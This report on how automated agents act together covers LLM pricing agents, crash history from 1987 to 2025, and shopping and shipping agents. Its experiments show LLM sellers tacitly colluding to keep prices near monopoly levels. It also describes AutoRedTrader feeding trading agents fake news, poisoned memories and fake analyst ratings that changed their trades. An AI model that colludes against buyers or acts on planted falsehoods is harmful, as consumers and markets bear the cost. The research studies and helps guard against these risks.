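Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions. They averaged $1.69 over the last 50 periods with the second version, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Prices were substantially higher with the first version, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to rather than what they knew, because agents with either version answered "yes" in all 20 trials when asked whether a lower price would sell more.

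Fish and colleagues also made a more deliberate change, telling agents with the second version to prefer earlier profits to later ones. This should have made a price cut more attractive, but the average price stayed at $1.69, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. The agents may have thought more about the future simply because the instructions mentioned it.

To test whether such thoughts affect prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price averaged about 4 cents higher than in the original run. When the sentence was about undercutting, the price averaged about 4 cents lower. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone could not have moved prices in opposite directions.

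The tendency also appears in a newer model but varies between models. Two GPT-5.2 agents with the first version of the instructions averaged $1.79. Garra (2026) repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first version and 29% with the second, and rarely or never exceeded the monopoly price. The effect of the wording therefore carried over to DeepSeek-V3.1 better than the price level did.

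### When the sellers differ

Keppo and colleagues varied one feature of the sellers at a time. Most of their agents ran on an open 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The prompt set δ to 0.95 for "patient" agents and to 0 for "myopic" ones. The researchers repeated some of the pairings with GPT-5-mini.

| Sellers | DeepSeek-based agents | GPT-5-mini agents |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | $2.31 |
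| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | $2.00 |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | $2.09 |
| Both myopic | $1.47 | $1.05 |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | $1.78 | not tested |
| Language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | not tested |
| Language model and Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | not tested |

Differences in patience and information lowered prices, as the theory predicts. GPT-5-mini's prices fell by about 14% when the agents differed in patience and about 10% when they differed in information. Because they stayed above the monopoly price of $1.92, "fragile" is too strong a word for this result.

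These results provide little evidence about lineage. The patient and myopic agents were copies of one model with different instructions, and the larger and smaller models both derive from DeepSeek-R1. Only the pairs that included a Q-learning program had two different kinds of seller. Their prices never settled, and the table lists the lower of the two sellers' final prices, which understates the average.

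Lee tested lineage directly by using the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models as sellers in a four-seller market. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05. Lee measured collusion as the share of the gap between competitive profit (0%) and monopoly profit (100%) that the sellers captured. With four copies of one model, the result was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and −15% for GPT.

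The GPT agents earned little because their average price of $2.62 was well above the monopoly price, so many customers bought nothing. As with the $23 million book on Amazon, the programs raised prices in response to each other without increasing anyone's profits.

Sellers captured 31% of the extra profit in mixed markets and 40% in single-model ones, a difference that could be due to chance, so Lee concludes that mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion. But this measure counts the GPT agents' excessive prices as a lack of collusion. Because buyers care about the price, the next table compares each mixed market's average price with the average for the single-model markets of the same models.

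| Models in the market | Average price when mixed | Average of the single-model markets | Share of extra profit when mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | $2.08 | $2.10 | 92% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | $1.82 | $1.90 | 73% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | $1.56 | $1.71 | 33% |
| Gemini and GPT | $2.06 | $2.46 | 35% |
| Claude and GPT | $1.55 | $2.27 | −4% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | $1.55 | $2.07 | −11% |
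| All four | $1.41 | $2.08 | 2% |

The mixed market had the lower price in all seven cases. The difference was small without GPT, and for Gemini and Claude it was only 2 cents, which may be chance. With all four models it was 67 cents. Variety helped buyers in this experiment, though two strongly collusive models were just as bad for buyers together as apart.

Copies of the same model tended towards the same price even before they could react to one another. Every Gemini agent in every run opened at $3.00, and every Claude agent at $2.50. In 4 of the 20 Gemini-only markets, all four copies stayed at $3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. "Collusion" describes this outcome poorly, because the copies matched prices by starting at the same one, and the result hurt them.

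A Gemini agent usually raised the prices at which a mixed market settled, but the other models benefited more. In the market with DeepSeek, the Gemini agents charged $1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents $1.79, and this lower price gave DeepSeek the larger profit. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT agents reached stable prices, compared with 102 of 120 without them. One model that keeps changing its prices can therefore prevent a whole market from stabilizing, so adding a different model does not necessarily make a market more stable.

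The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues gave some agents the full history of both sellers' prices and had them post one price each period. Two such agents could keep prices high even in the market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Other agents received a summary of their own past profits and assigned probabilities to a range of prices, revising these choices only periodically. Two agents of this type moved towards the competitive price. When one agent of each type competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. A regulator that knew only which model each firm used could not have predicted these outcomes.

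### Speculators who hold back

Traders can collude by trading less. Suppose two speculators know that an asset priced at $100 is worth $110, and each share they buy raises the price by $1. If each places the most profitable order given the other's, they buy 3.33 shares each, the price rises to $106.67 and each earns $11.11. If they collude and each buy only 2.5 shares, they earn $12.50 apiece, but the price stops at $105 and so reflects less of what they know.

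Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market of this kind with Q-learning speculators. Goldstein (2026) reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the programs learned to hold back when there was either little or a lot of random trading by others, but not at levels in between. With little random trading, they used a price trigger: they traded aggressively if the price moved past a certain level, which suggested that someone had traded too much. With a lot of random trading, they had learned from unlucky losses to avoid aggressive trades, even when these would have been profitable. Goldstein calls the price-trigger mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learned avoidance "artificial stupidity".

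Goldstein argues that such experiments apply well to real markets because algorithms, unlike people, do not know whether they are in a laboratory. That is true, but the experimental market can still differ from a real one because the researchers chose the amount of random trading and the algorithms' rivals. Their results show how strongly outcomes depend on the amount of random trading.

The follow-up, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, gives the speculators a form of Q-learning that can plan ahead, and adds trend-chasers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. After good news, the speculators buy heavily together, which draws in the trend-chasers and pushes the price above the asset's worth. The speculators then sell, and the price drops back. Goldstein calls this a "crash-like reversal" in his slides. The speculators never communicate, and they profit at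 the trend-chasers' expense.

Collusion here creates the conditions for a cascade among other traders. The trend-chasers' reactions supply the loop gain, which when high makes it more profitable for someone else to start the move. Funds that automatically sell after prices fall could be targeted in the same way, although the study has not tested them.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had detailed price records but did not know which stations used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt, lasting changes in a station's pricing behaviour, such as how often it changed prices and how fast it responded to rivals. Lee reports that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not after only one had.

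The duopoly example suggests why. A seller that cuts its price from $1.92 to $1.66 gains 7.4 per period until its rival responds. If the rival takes ten periods to respond, the seller gains 74, which only a long punishment can outweigh. A station with software can therefore profit from undercutting a slow rival, but neither station gains much from a cut once both respond quickly.

Keppo and colleagues suggest that margins may have risen only when the stations' algorithms were alike. The evidence cannot settle this, because a change in a station's pricing habits can suggest that it started using software, but not which software. Two stations with different software might have responded to each other just as quickly. Inferring software use from pricing habits could also misclassify a station whose owner changed its pricing policy for another reason.

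According to Lee, Brown and MacKay found that prices can rise for all sellers even when only some of them adopt faster pricing. Fish and colleagues cite work by Adams and colleagues (2026) in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Successful firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so this pattern alone does not show that AI caused the growth.

### Whether a price war is a cascade

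Collusion and cascades both depend on agents reacting to one another, and neither requires communication. But collusion usually takes many rounds and is profitable for the agents, so learning tends to reinforce it. A cascade of selling can be over in minutes and often costs the sellers money, and an agent may experience too few of them to learn from.

The number of agents also affects collusion and cascades differently. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, three patient agents settled at $2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers but also a round number. Four settled at $1.63, and five had not settled after 1,000 periods, when their lowest price averaged $1.51. The researchers describe $1.51 as only 3% above the competitive level, but they use the benchmark for two sellers. The competitive price for five is about $1.31, so the agents were still 15% above it. Even so,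 a thousand traders would find it hard to collude, because nobody would notice one of them cheating, but they could still all sell at once.

A price war looks more like a cascade, since one cut can prompt another. In the simplest theory it has a sharp threshold, because any cut the rival notices ends the high price permanently. The price trigger Goldstein describes is also a threshold, and an outsider's large trade might cross it even if every speculator was still colluding.

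The language-model sellers reacted more gradually. Fish and colleagues estimated how each seller's price followed the previous period's prices. In the runs with higher prices, a seller's price moved by about 48% of any change in its own previous price and 10% of any change in its rival's. If both prices fall by 10 cents, they are still about 6 cents below their earlier level in the next period and 3 cents below it in the one after, so the price war gradually ends.

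Those reactions also seem too mild to deter a cut. If one seller lowers its price by 10 cents, its rival's later cuts add up to only about 4 cents over many periods. Starting from the monopoly price, the first seller would gain 4.3 in the first period and lose about 2 in total from its rival's response. The agents may therefore keep prices high more because they repeat earlier prices, or to avoid a price war that rarely comes, than because rivals actually punish cuts. These figures are averages, however, and could hide a few severe price wars.

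Lee's data suggest that the risk of a chain of price cuts falls over time. During periods 2 to 30, a DeepSeek agent cut its price 63% of the time after a rival newly undercut it. If three rivals each react this way, one cut leads to about 1.9 more on average, enough for a chain to grow. After period 30, the rate fell to 31%, or about 0.9 further cuts, so a chain would tend to die out. The average number of further cuts fell from 1.6 to 0.5 for Claude and from 1.5 to 0.7 for Gemini. These are rough estimates, because some agents would have lowered their prices anyway and a single cut does not always undercut all three rivals.

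The DeepSeek-only markets also ended in two ways. Half fell close to the competitive price through a series of one-cent cuts, and the other half settled at $1.60 to $2.20. A tipping point would produce such a split, but random differences in the early periods could too. To test for a tipping point, a researcher could use Fish and colleagues' method of restarting a run. They could copy one settled market many times, force a cut of 1, 5 or 20 cents in each copy, and see whether the rivals' response grows steadily with the cut or jumps at a certain size.

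## Automated trading crashes from 1987 to today

Automated selling has contributed to market crashes since at least October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 31% in four trading days. It fell 22.6% on Monday 19 October. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, had records of individual trades, so its report can show who sold, when, and under which rule.

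### October 1987 and portfolio insurance

Two pieces of news started the stock market's fall on Wednesday 14 October 1987. The US trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than investors had expected, which pushed up interest rates. Members of a congressional committee also proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers, and the shares of likely takeover targets collapsed.

Many large investors at the time followed the same rule, called portfolio insurance, which aims to limit a fund's losses by selling stocks as prices fall and buying them as prices rise. A computer model calculates how much stock the fund should hold at each price. Under a typical model, a fund would sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall. Such programs covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of stock. In Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of the task force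 recalls that a firm called LOR and its imitators had sold the idea to too many investors.

Most insurers sold stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows an index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate stocks. Their sales pushed futures in Chicago below the value of the stocks in New York. Other traders, index arbitrageurs, bought the cheap futures and sold the stocks, which brought stock prices down too. The lower prices then triggered more sales under the insurers' models.

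By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10%. Under their models, portfolio insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could work out that more sales were coming, so some sold first and hoped to buy back at lower prices. When many investors follow the same rule, outsiders can easily predict their sales, and a cascade can spread as traders sell in anticipation.

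On Monday, October 19, 1987, portfolio insurers accounted for over 40% of futures trading, not counting the exchange's own floor traders. Three of them sold futures equivalent to $2.8 billion of stock. After about 2 p.m., delays in the New York Stock Exchange's order system discouraged the arbitrageurs, who had been among the main buyers of futures. The futures ended the day down 29%.

On Tuesday morning the US central bank promised to supply the financial system with cash. Prices jumped at the opening but soon fell again, and the futures lost 27% between 10:00 and 12:15, when the Chicago exchange suspended trading. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures trading resumed. The market recovered only after large companies announced they would buy back their own shares, and the Dow closed up 102 points for the day.

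The suspension of futures trading is the closest thing to an experiment in the record of 1987, because it shut most portfolio insurers out of the market for 45 minutes. The price changes before and after it fit the feedback account well. But the suspension also hid the very low futures prices that had scared off stock buyers, and it kept buyers from choosing cheaper futures over stocks. The rally therefore cannot show how much the insurers' selling mattered.

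The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, rejected what it called the "cascade theory" in its own report, CFTC (1988). It argued that the theory relied on assumptions that might not match how people traded. It saw the interaction between futures and stocks as at most a brief realignment of prices that resulted from a wider fall in the market rather than causing it.

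The size of the insured portfolios partly supports this objection. The task force estimated that households directly held about $2.25 trillion of stock, or 60% of the US total, which puts the whole market at about $3.75 trillion. Insured portfolios made up only about 2% of that. If selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 2.5%, as in the earlier example, the insurers' rule gives a loop gain of only about 0.1. Price impact would have to be about ten times as high for the insurers alone to cause a runaway fall.

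Price impact was probably far above normal that week, since the market lost almost a third of its value while only 3% of all shares changed hands. But in the task force's sample of large institutions, mutual funds sold more stock on Monday than portfolio insurers did, partly because their customers were withdrawing money. London was also down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, though some of that drop was a delayed reaction to Friday, when a storm had closed the London market. Most likely, bad news started the fall, and the insurers and the traders who anticipated them made it much deeper.

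### August 2007: losses in a calm market

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose stocks by computer lost large sums within three days. The US stock market as a whole rose on the first two of those days, so most investors noticed nothing unusual.

The funds were "market neutral", meaning that they bought stocks their models ranked high and bet against an equal value of stocks their models ranked low. When such a fund closes its positions, it sells the high-ranked stocks and buys back the low-ranked ones, so any fund with similar holdings loses on both sides. If a fund has $4 of high-ranked stocks and $4 of bets against low-ranked stocks for every $1 of its own money, a 1% move against it on each side costs 8% of its capital, even if the market index does not change.

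The funds' holdings were secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, calculated what a simple, well-known strategy would have earned. Each day, the strategy buys the previous day's losing stocks and bets against the winners. Without extra borrowing, it lost about 6.9% from Tuesday to Thursday and gained 5.9% on Friday.

Khandani and Lo suggested that a large fund had closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments, and that this caused losses at similar funds, which then also sold. The rebound supports their explanation, because prices would probably have stayed down if the favoured companies had received bad news. But they inferred the funds' similarity from the test strategy's losses, and they could not observe which fund sold first or how many others followed.

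Similar positions are a separate source of risk from a common signal or similar rules. Two funds can reach the same holdings by different methods, and one fund's sales will then hurt the other. A comparison of AI agents' models would therefore miss some of the risk unless it also covered what the agents own.

### 6 May 2010: the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, futures on the S&P 500 index fell about 5% in under five minutes and recovered almost as fast. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated jointly. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the agencies' report at length and add their own analysis of the trading records.

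The regulators traced the start of the crash to one sale by a mutual fund company. At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous, the company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in stocks it owned. The seller was Waddell & Reed, according to an internal exchange document that Reuters obtained and NBC 5 reported on.

The company used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next. But volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If that doubled the volume, the program would try to sell 18,000, even though no additional buyers wanted to hold them.

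By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Futures began to recover when trading resumed, but many individual stocks kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

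Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every trade in these futures over four days, with an identifier for each account. They looked for accounts that traded often but kept their holdings close to zero, and called the 16 most active of them high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for 34% of trading volume in the three days before the crash and 29% on the day of the crash, so as a group they did not leave the market.

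They also never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, and fewer than 6,000 together with about 190 slower intermediaries. In the minutes before the low point, however, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers took. A third group bought most of that excess, probably while selling stocks. As in 1987, that would have carried the fall from futures to stocks.

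Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the statistical link between price changes and these traders' holdings had not changed from the previous three days, when they had also tended to buy in the same second as prices rose and sell as prices fell. The link did change for the slower intermediaries. A trading rule can therefore look harmless for days and then deepen a crash without being changed.

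### Rival explanations of the flash crash

The regulators' account starts with the large seller. No other trader had changed its position in these futures by as much in one day that year, and prices collapsed soon after the sale began. Nanex, a market-data firm, objected that the seller had only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would put less pressure on prices. But a later study found that about half of the seller's orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. A stronger objection is that the program sold the remaining 40,000 or so contracts while prices were recovering, so the size of the sale cannot explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

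Other explanations focus on that shortage. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the same research, concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. Other researchers reported that intermediaries had been losing money to better-informed traders for hours beforehand, which would have given them a reason to hold back. They inferred this from a statistical measure of buying and selling pressure, since nobody could observe what the traders knew.

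Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, attribute the crash to a breakdown in the links between markets. Someone who sells on one exchange normally reaches buyers on all of them, because arbitrageurs buy where the price is low and sell where it is high. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller reaches only the buyers on that exchange, and a sale that the whole market could absorb may overwhelm it. INSEAD Knowledge, summarizing the research, reports that prices diverged across exchanges just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were the first to crash.

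That order of events fits the explanation, though Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Arbitrageurs might have left the most troubled stocks first because they saw trouble coming, which would make the broken links an early symptom of the crash.

The case for broken links is stronger for individual stocks than for futures. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, several stocks kept falling after the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in them, because orders moved to other venues with fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble fell to $39.37 and Accenture to one cent, both about two minutes after futures trading had resumed. CME had an interest in clearing its own market of blame, but the trade times support this part of its account.

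US authorities later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with faking selling pressure by placing large orders that he did not intend to fill. He pleaded guilty, but he had done the same on many other days when no crash followed, so at most his orders added to selling pressure that already existed.

These explanations mostly cover different stages of the crash. The large sale explains its timing, the intermediaries' small holdings explain why futures fell so fast, and the broken links explain the absurd prices of some stocks. None of these explanations requires the traders to have used the same program.

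### Four later episodes

A false report caused a much smaller crash on 23 April 2013. Hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US stock indexes fell about 1% within three minutes and recovered within a few more, once it was clear the report was false. This is the clearest case of a common shock. Commentators blamed programs that trade on the news, but human traders could read the message too. We also cannot tell from the short fall how many sellers were reacting to the message and how many to the price.

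On 15 October 2014, buying of US government bonds suddenly surged. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rose back, as prices jumped and then dropped. Weak sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but no news explained those twelve minutes. Five US agencies investigated and found no single cause. Fast trading firms had kept trading but offered smaller amounts, while banks had quoted less attractive prices or withdrawn for a time. Both responses protect a firm from losses, but they also make the next order move the price further.

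The British pound fell about 9% against the dollar within minutes on 7 October 2016, just after midnight in London, and soon regained much of the loss. A 2017 BIS report found several causes. Few traders were at work at that hour, and some traders who had sold options had to sell pounds as the price fell. A pause in futures trading also seems to have led some firms that relied on data from that market to stop quoting prices. If so, the loss of a shared data source affected all of these firms at once.

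The crypto crash of 10 October 2025 began when President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by more than a tenth, and many smaller coins fell much further. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions within a day, according to the data company CoinGlass, because traders who had borrowed to buy no longer had enough collateral.

Novotny gives a formula for how far the price can fall before such a trader must sell:

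*B* = (1/λ − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

Here λ is the size of the position divided by the trader's own money, and *m* is the minimum share of the position that this money must cover. If *m* is 5%, a trader whose position is three times their own money can withstand a fall of about 30%, but at ten times they can withstand only about 5%. In Novotny's simulations, the size of the fall traders could withstand determined when forced selling rose sharply. Raising *m* was as dangerous as allowing more borrowing, because it also meant that a smaller fall would force a sale.

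In this case, the exchanges set the shared rule. An AI agent that would never choose to sell in a panic would still lose its position at the same price as any other trader with the same buffer, so differences among models offer no protection here. The forced selling ended as the weakest positions disappeared. Some exchanges also closed part of the profitable positions on the other side to cover losses.

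Smaller events of this kind are common in crypto markets. Pham and colleagues searched records of one bitcoin futures contract for falls of more than 3% within five minutes. They found 66 crash-like events between June 2020 and December 2024, or a little over one a month. In 43 of them, the price soon recovered at least half of the loss.

### Shared methods: shown or assumed

The table sorts the seven episodes by what seems to have made traders act together.

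| Episode | Main cause of the joint action | Evidence that traders shared a method |
|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Common shock, then reaction to falling prices | Strong: investigators identified the insurers and their rule |
| August 2007 | Similar positions | Indirect: a test strategy lost money at the same time |
| May 2010 | Reaction to one large sale | Partial: intermediaries all kept their holdings small |
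| April 2013 | Common shock | Assumed |
| October 2014 | Probably reaction to others' trades | Weak: types of firm responded in similar ways |
| October 2016 | Reaction to others' trades in a thin market | Partial: some firms relied on the same data |
| October 2025 | Common shock, then forced sales | Strong: exchanges publish their rules |

The evidence for 2010 is weaker than it seems. Kirilenko and colleagues chose their high-frequency traders for keeping small holdings, so the accounts were bound to be alike in that respect. The published results combine the 16 accounts for confidentiality, which hides any differences in how they traded. The data also include only completed trades, so they don't show which traders cancelled their offers to buy.

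Even for the 1987 crash, the evidence shows only that many investors followed one rule, not that a variety of rules would have prevented it. The best comparison is between what the portfolio insurers sold and what their models required. According to the task force, they sold only a small fraction of the required amount. Delays and human hesitation probably made the fall smaller than it would have been if every program had traded automatically.

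### Language models in live markets

Language-model agents did not yet exist during the crashes up to 2016. They existed by October 2025, but the tariff threat and the exchanges' rules are enough to explain that crash. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the November 2026 survey of trading agents, finds that almost all research on the danger of such agents failing together has used simulations.

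The survey covers Alpha Arena, a public contest in which six leading models traded crypto contracts with real money, including borrowed money. For each trade, a model had to state how much it was borrowing, its reasons, its confidence and its exit plan. Most of the models lost money over the short season, and their more confident trades did no better than the others. The contest could not show whether such agents would set off a cascade, because six accounts cannot move the price of bitcoin.

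Other tests let agents trade at live prices, often with imaginary money. One test ran nine models over 24 trading days, during which the S&P 500 fell 6.9%, and only one model made a profit. In another, models kept to distinct, stable trading styles. A third, Agent Market Arena, found that an agent's profit depended more on its design, such as how it stored memories and divided up tasks, than on the model it used. This suggests firms could build quite different traders from one model. The result is weak evidence about crashes, though, because agents with different profits over several weeks could still all sell on the same bad day.

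Investors' use of language models for advice or forecasts also provides indirect evidence. One study in the survey found that a model's reading of headlines helped predict the next day's stock returns, but less well as the use of language models spread. This was probably because more investors were trading on similar readings, so prices adjusted sooner. However, the study did not identify who was trading, and other investors could also have become faster for unrelated reasons.

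A test called AutoRedTrader exposed trading agents to fake financial news, a modern counterpart to the false White House report, and refined the news based on how the agents responded. Of the fake items, 69% reached the stage at which an agent made its decision, and 27% changed the trade. In a different test, false information in an agent's memory persisted from one session to the next. The market recovered within minutes in 2013 because people learned that the White House report was false, but an agent that had stored such a report might act on it days later unless someone corrected its memory.

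How often live agents herd is still unknown. The survey found that trading models copied an analyst's rating when one appeared in their context, even a fake one, whereas Hansen and Lee's agents mostly relied on their own signals. The herding measure mentioned earlier, which Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny developed for fund managers, has this formula:

*H* = |*b* − *p*| − *c*

Here *b* is the share of traders in one stock who are buying, *p* is the average share across all stocks, and *c* is the gap between them that chance alone would produce. Suppose 100 agents trade a stock and 70 of them buy, while the average share across all stocks is 0.50. The gap is 0.20, and chance would produce about 0.04, so *H* is 0.16. No study in the survey had applied this measure to live trading, and none had tried a simple correlation of agents' positions.

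Neither *H* nor an exchange's records can distinguish a common shock from copying. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know when each agent received the news, which of others' trades it could see and which model it used. They could then compare pairs of agents that share a model with pairs that do not, after the same news. Exchanges record who placed an order and when, but only the firm that runs the agent might have a record of the model it used. According to the survey, no study records how agents at different firms act together in a live market.

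A crash among such agents would also be harder to investigate than the 1987 crash. The task force could calculate from the insurers' formulas how much they were due to sell after a 10% fall, but language models have no such formula. When researchers repeatedly gave trading agents the same inputs, the leading models made the same decisions between 50% and 96% of the time. An investigator who reran the agents after a crash might therefore get different orders from the ones that caused it.

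## Agents that shop, moderate and post

A stock sale affects every other trader through the price. Agents outside finance often lack such a link. A shopping agent does not normally see what other agents have just bought, and a moderation agent may judge a post without knowing that another platform removed it. When such agents all make the same choice, the cause is more likely to be a shared disposition than a cascade.

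### What shopping agents choose

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. An agent receives a screenshot and an instruction to pick a good product for a typical person. The products come from real Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines.

Copies of the same model often chose the same few products, though different models favoured different products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of its fitness-watch trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. Two of the eight staplers never sold.

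To find out why, the researchers shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They then estimated how much each feature changed an agent's choice. The table applies their estimates to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
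| Gains an "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |

All three models tended to pick products from the top row, but GPT-4.1 tended to pick from the far left, Claude from the middle and Gemini from the right. If all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would pick the one at the top left 37% of the time. An equal mix of the three models would cut that position's share to about 21%, but the top row would still get about 70% of all purchases.

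These biases are hard to remove with instructions. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude or GPT-4.1. Position also mattered when the agents received a plain ranked list instead of a screenshot.

### A model update that moves demand

During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. Allouah and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the same products, prices and ratings. The Fitbit Versa's share fell by 25.1 percentage points, and a Kenmore washing machine's share fell by 25.6. A different desk lamp and a different toilet paper became the most popular in their categories.

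Suppose shoppers buy 10,000 watches a day from these eight listings, and agents running on this model make 40% of the purchases. After the update, the Versa loses 4,000 × 0.251, or about 1,000 sales a day, to the other seven watches, even though prices and shoppers' preferences haven't changed. Demand for lamps, toilet paper and washing machines also shifts among sellers on the same day. If these agents made only 10% of purchases, the Versa would lose about 250 sales a day.

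The update could start a cascade, though this shift alone is not one, if the shop ranked products by recent sales. The Versa might then drop to the bottom row, where the new version of Gemini was less likely to choose any given product. By the study's estimates, a product with a 20% share in the top row would have about 12% in the bottom row, which could lower its rank again. The experiment could not produce this loop because it shuffled positions at random.

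Sellers may also make themselves more vulnerable to updates by tailoring their listings to one model. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite a mousepad's title, the product's share rose by 21.8 points among GPT-4.1 shoppers and 5.3 points among Claude shoppers, but did not change significantly among Gemini shoppers.

### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with AI agents on both sides. Customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. Every model chose the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time. The researchers estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

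How much customers lose as a result is less clear. The related test of search order used three identical businesses, so an agent lost nothing by accepting the first offer if the offers were identical too. But other results suggest that haste can hurt customers. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them.

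When customers' agents prefer the first offer they receive, sales are spread among businesses if different ones reply first to different customers. If one business always has the fastest software, it gets nearly all the sales. The agents could not see one another's purchases, so a cascade was impossible in either case.

Some businesses made false claims of popularity, such as having more than 50,000 satisfied customers. Such claims increased payments from two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model influenced by false claims of popularity would probably respond to true ones too, so if a shop published live sales counts, agents using such models could copy one another's purchases.

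### Fifty shippers and one favourite carrier

In some markets, an option becomes more expensive when too many buyers choose it. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 50 companies whose AI agents each hire a trucking carrier every day for 30 days. Each agent ranks three of the 20 carriers, and its load goes to the highest-ranked one with room. Carriers raise their prices when demand exceeds their capacity. For example, a carrier that receives requests for five times its capacity charges 40% more the next day.

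On the first day, the most popular carrier was the first choice of between 14 and 37 of the 50 agents, depending on the run. When the researchers kept the same 20 carriers and switched between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the favourite stayed the same. In the market they describe in most detail, the favourite was the cheapest of the highly reliable, established carriers.

No agent had seen another's choice, so their agreement came from having the same information and judging it the same way. That judgement was sensible for any one company, but it caused crowding, because 37 average loads weigh almost 600 tons and no carrier could move more than 70 tons a day.

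The concentration then faded. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%, mostly because the capacity limit sent loads to other carriers. When the researchers slowed the price changes to a fifth of their usual speed, the favourite's share fell more slowly but ended at about the same level. The adjustment raised the average price companies paid from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit.

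The three most popular carriers' share of first choices fell from 79% to 42%, still well above the 18% expected if agents had chosen at random. Ratings made no detectable difference. The share was between 43% and 46% whether agents saw live customer ratings, frozen ratings or each carrier's true reliability. But reliability did not affect deliveries in this simulation, so agents lost nothing by ignoring it. Ratings might matter more where an unreliable carrier loses the freight.

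Splitting the agents among the three companies' models lowered the final share only from 46% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing each carrier's popularity had no clear effect either, although recommendation counts did have an effect in the song experiment. This may be because these agents could also use prices and capacity to choose.

Displaying each carrier's remaining capacity reduced the final share to 29% and doubled the companies' average gain per load. Remaining capacity indirectly shows agents what others have chosen that day, which spread them out here because a full truck can't take another load. Agents' reactions to each other cause a cascade only when one agent's choice makes the same choice more attractive to others.

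Ezaki and colleagues regard the first-day result as an upper bound, because all 50 agents used the same prompt apart from a stated priority such as cost or reliability. Real companies would have different contracts, software and instructions. None of these three studies used records of purchases that agents made for real customers, so it is still unknown how concentrated those purchases are.

### How often moderators agree

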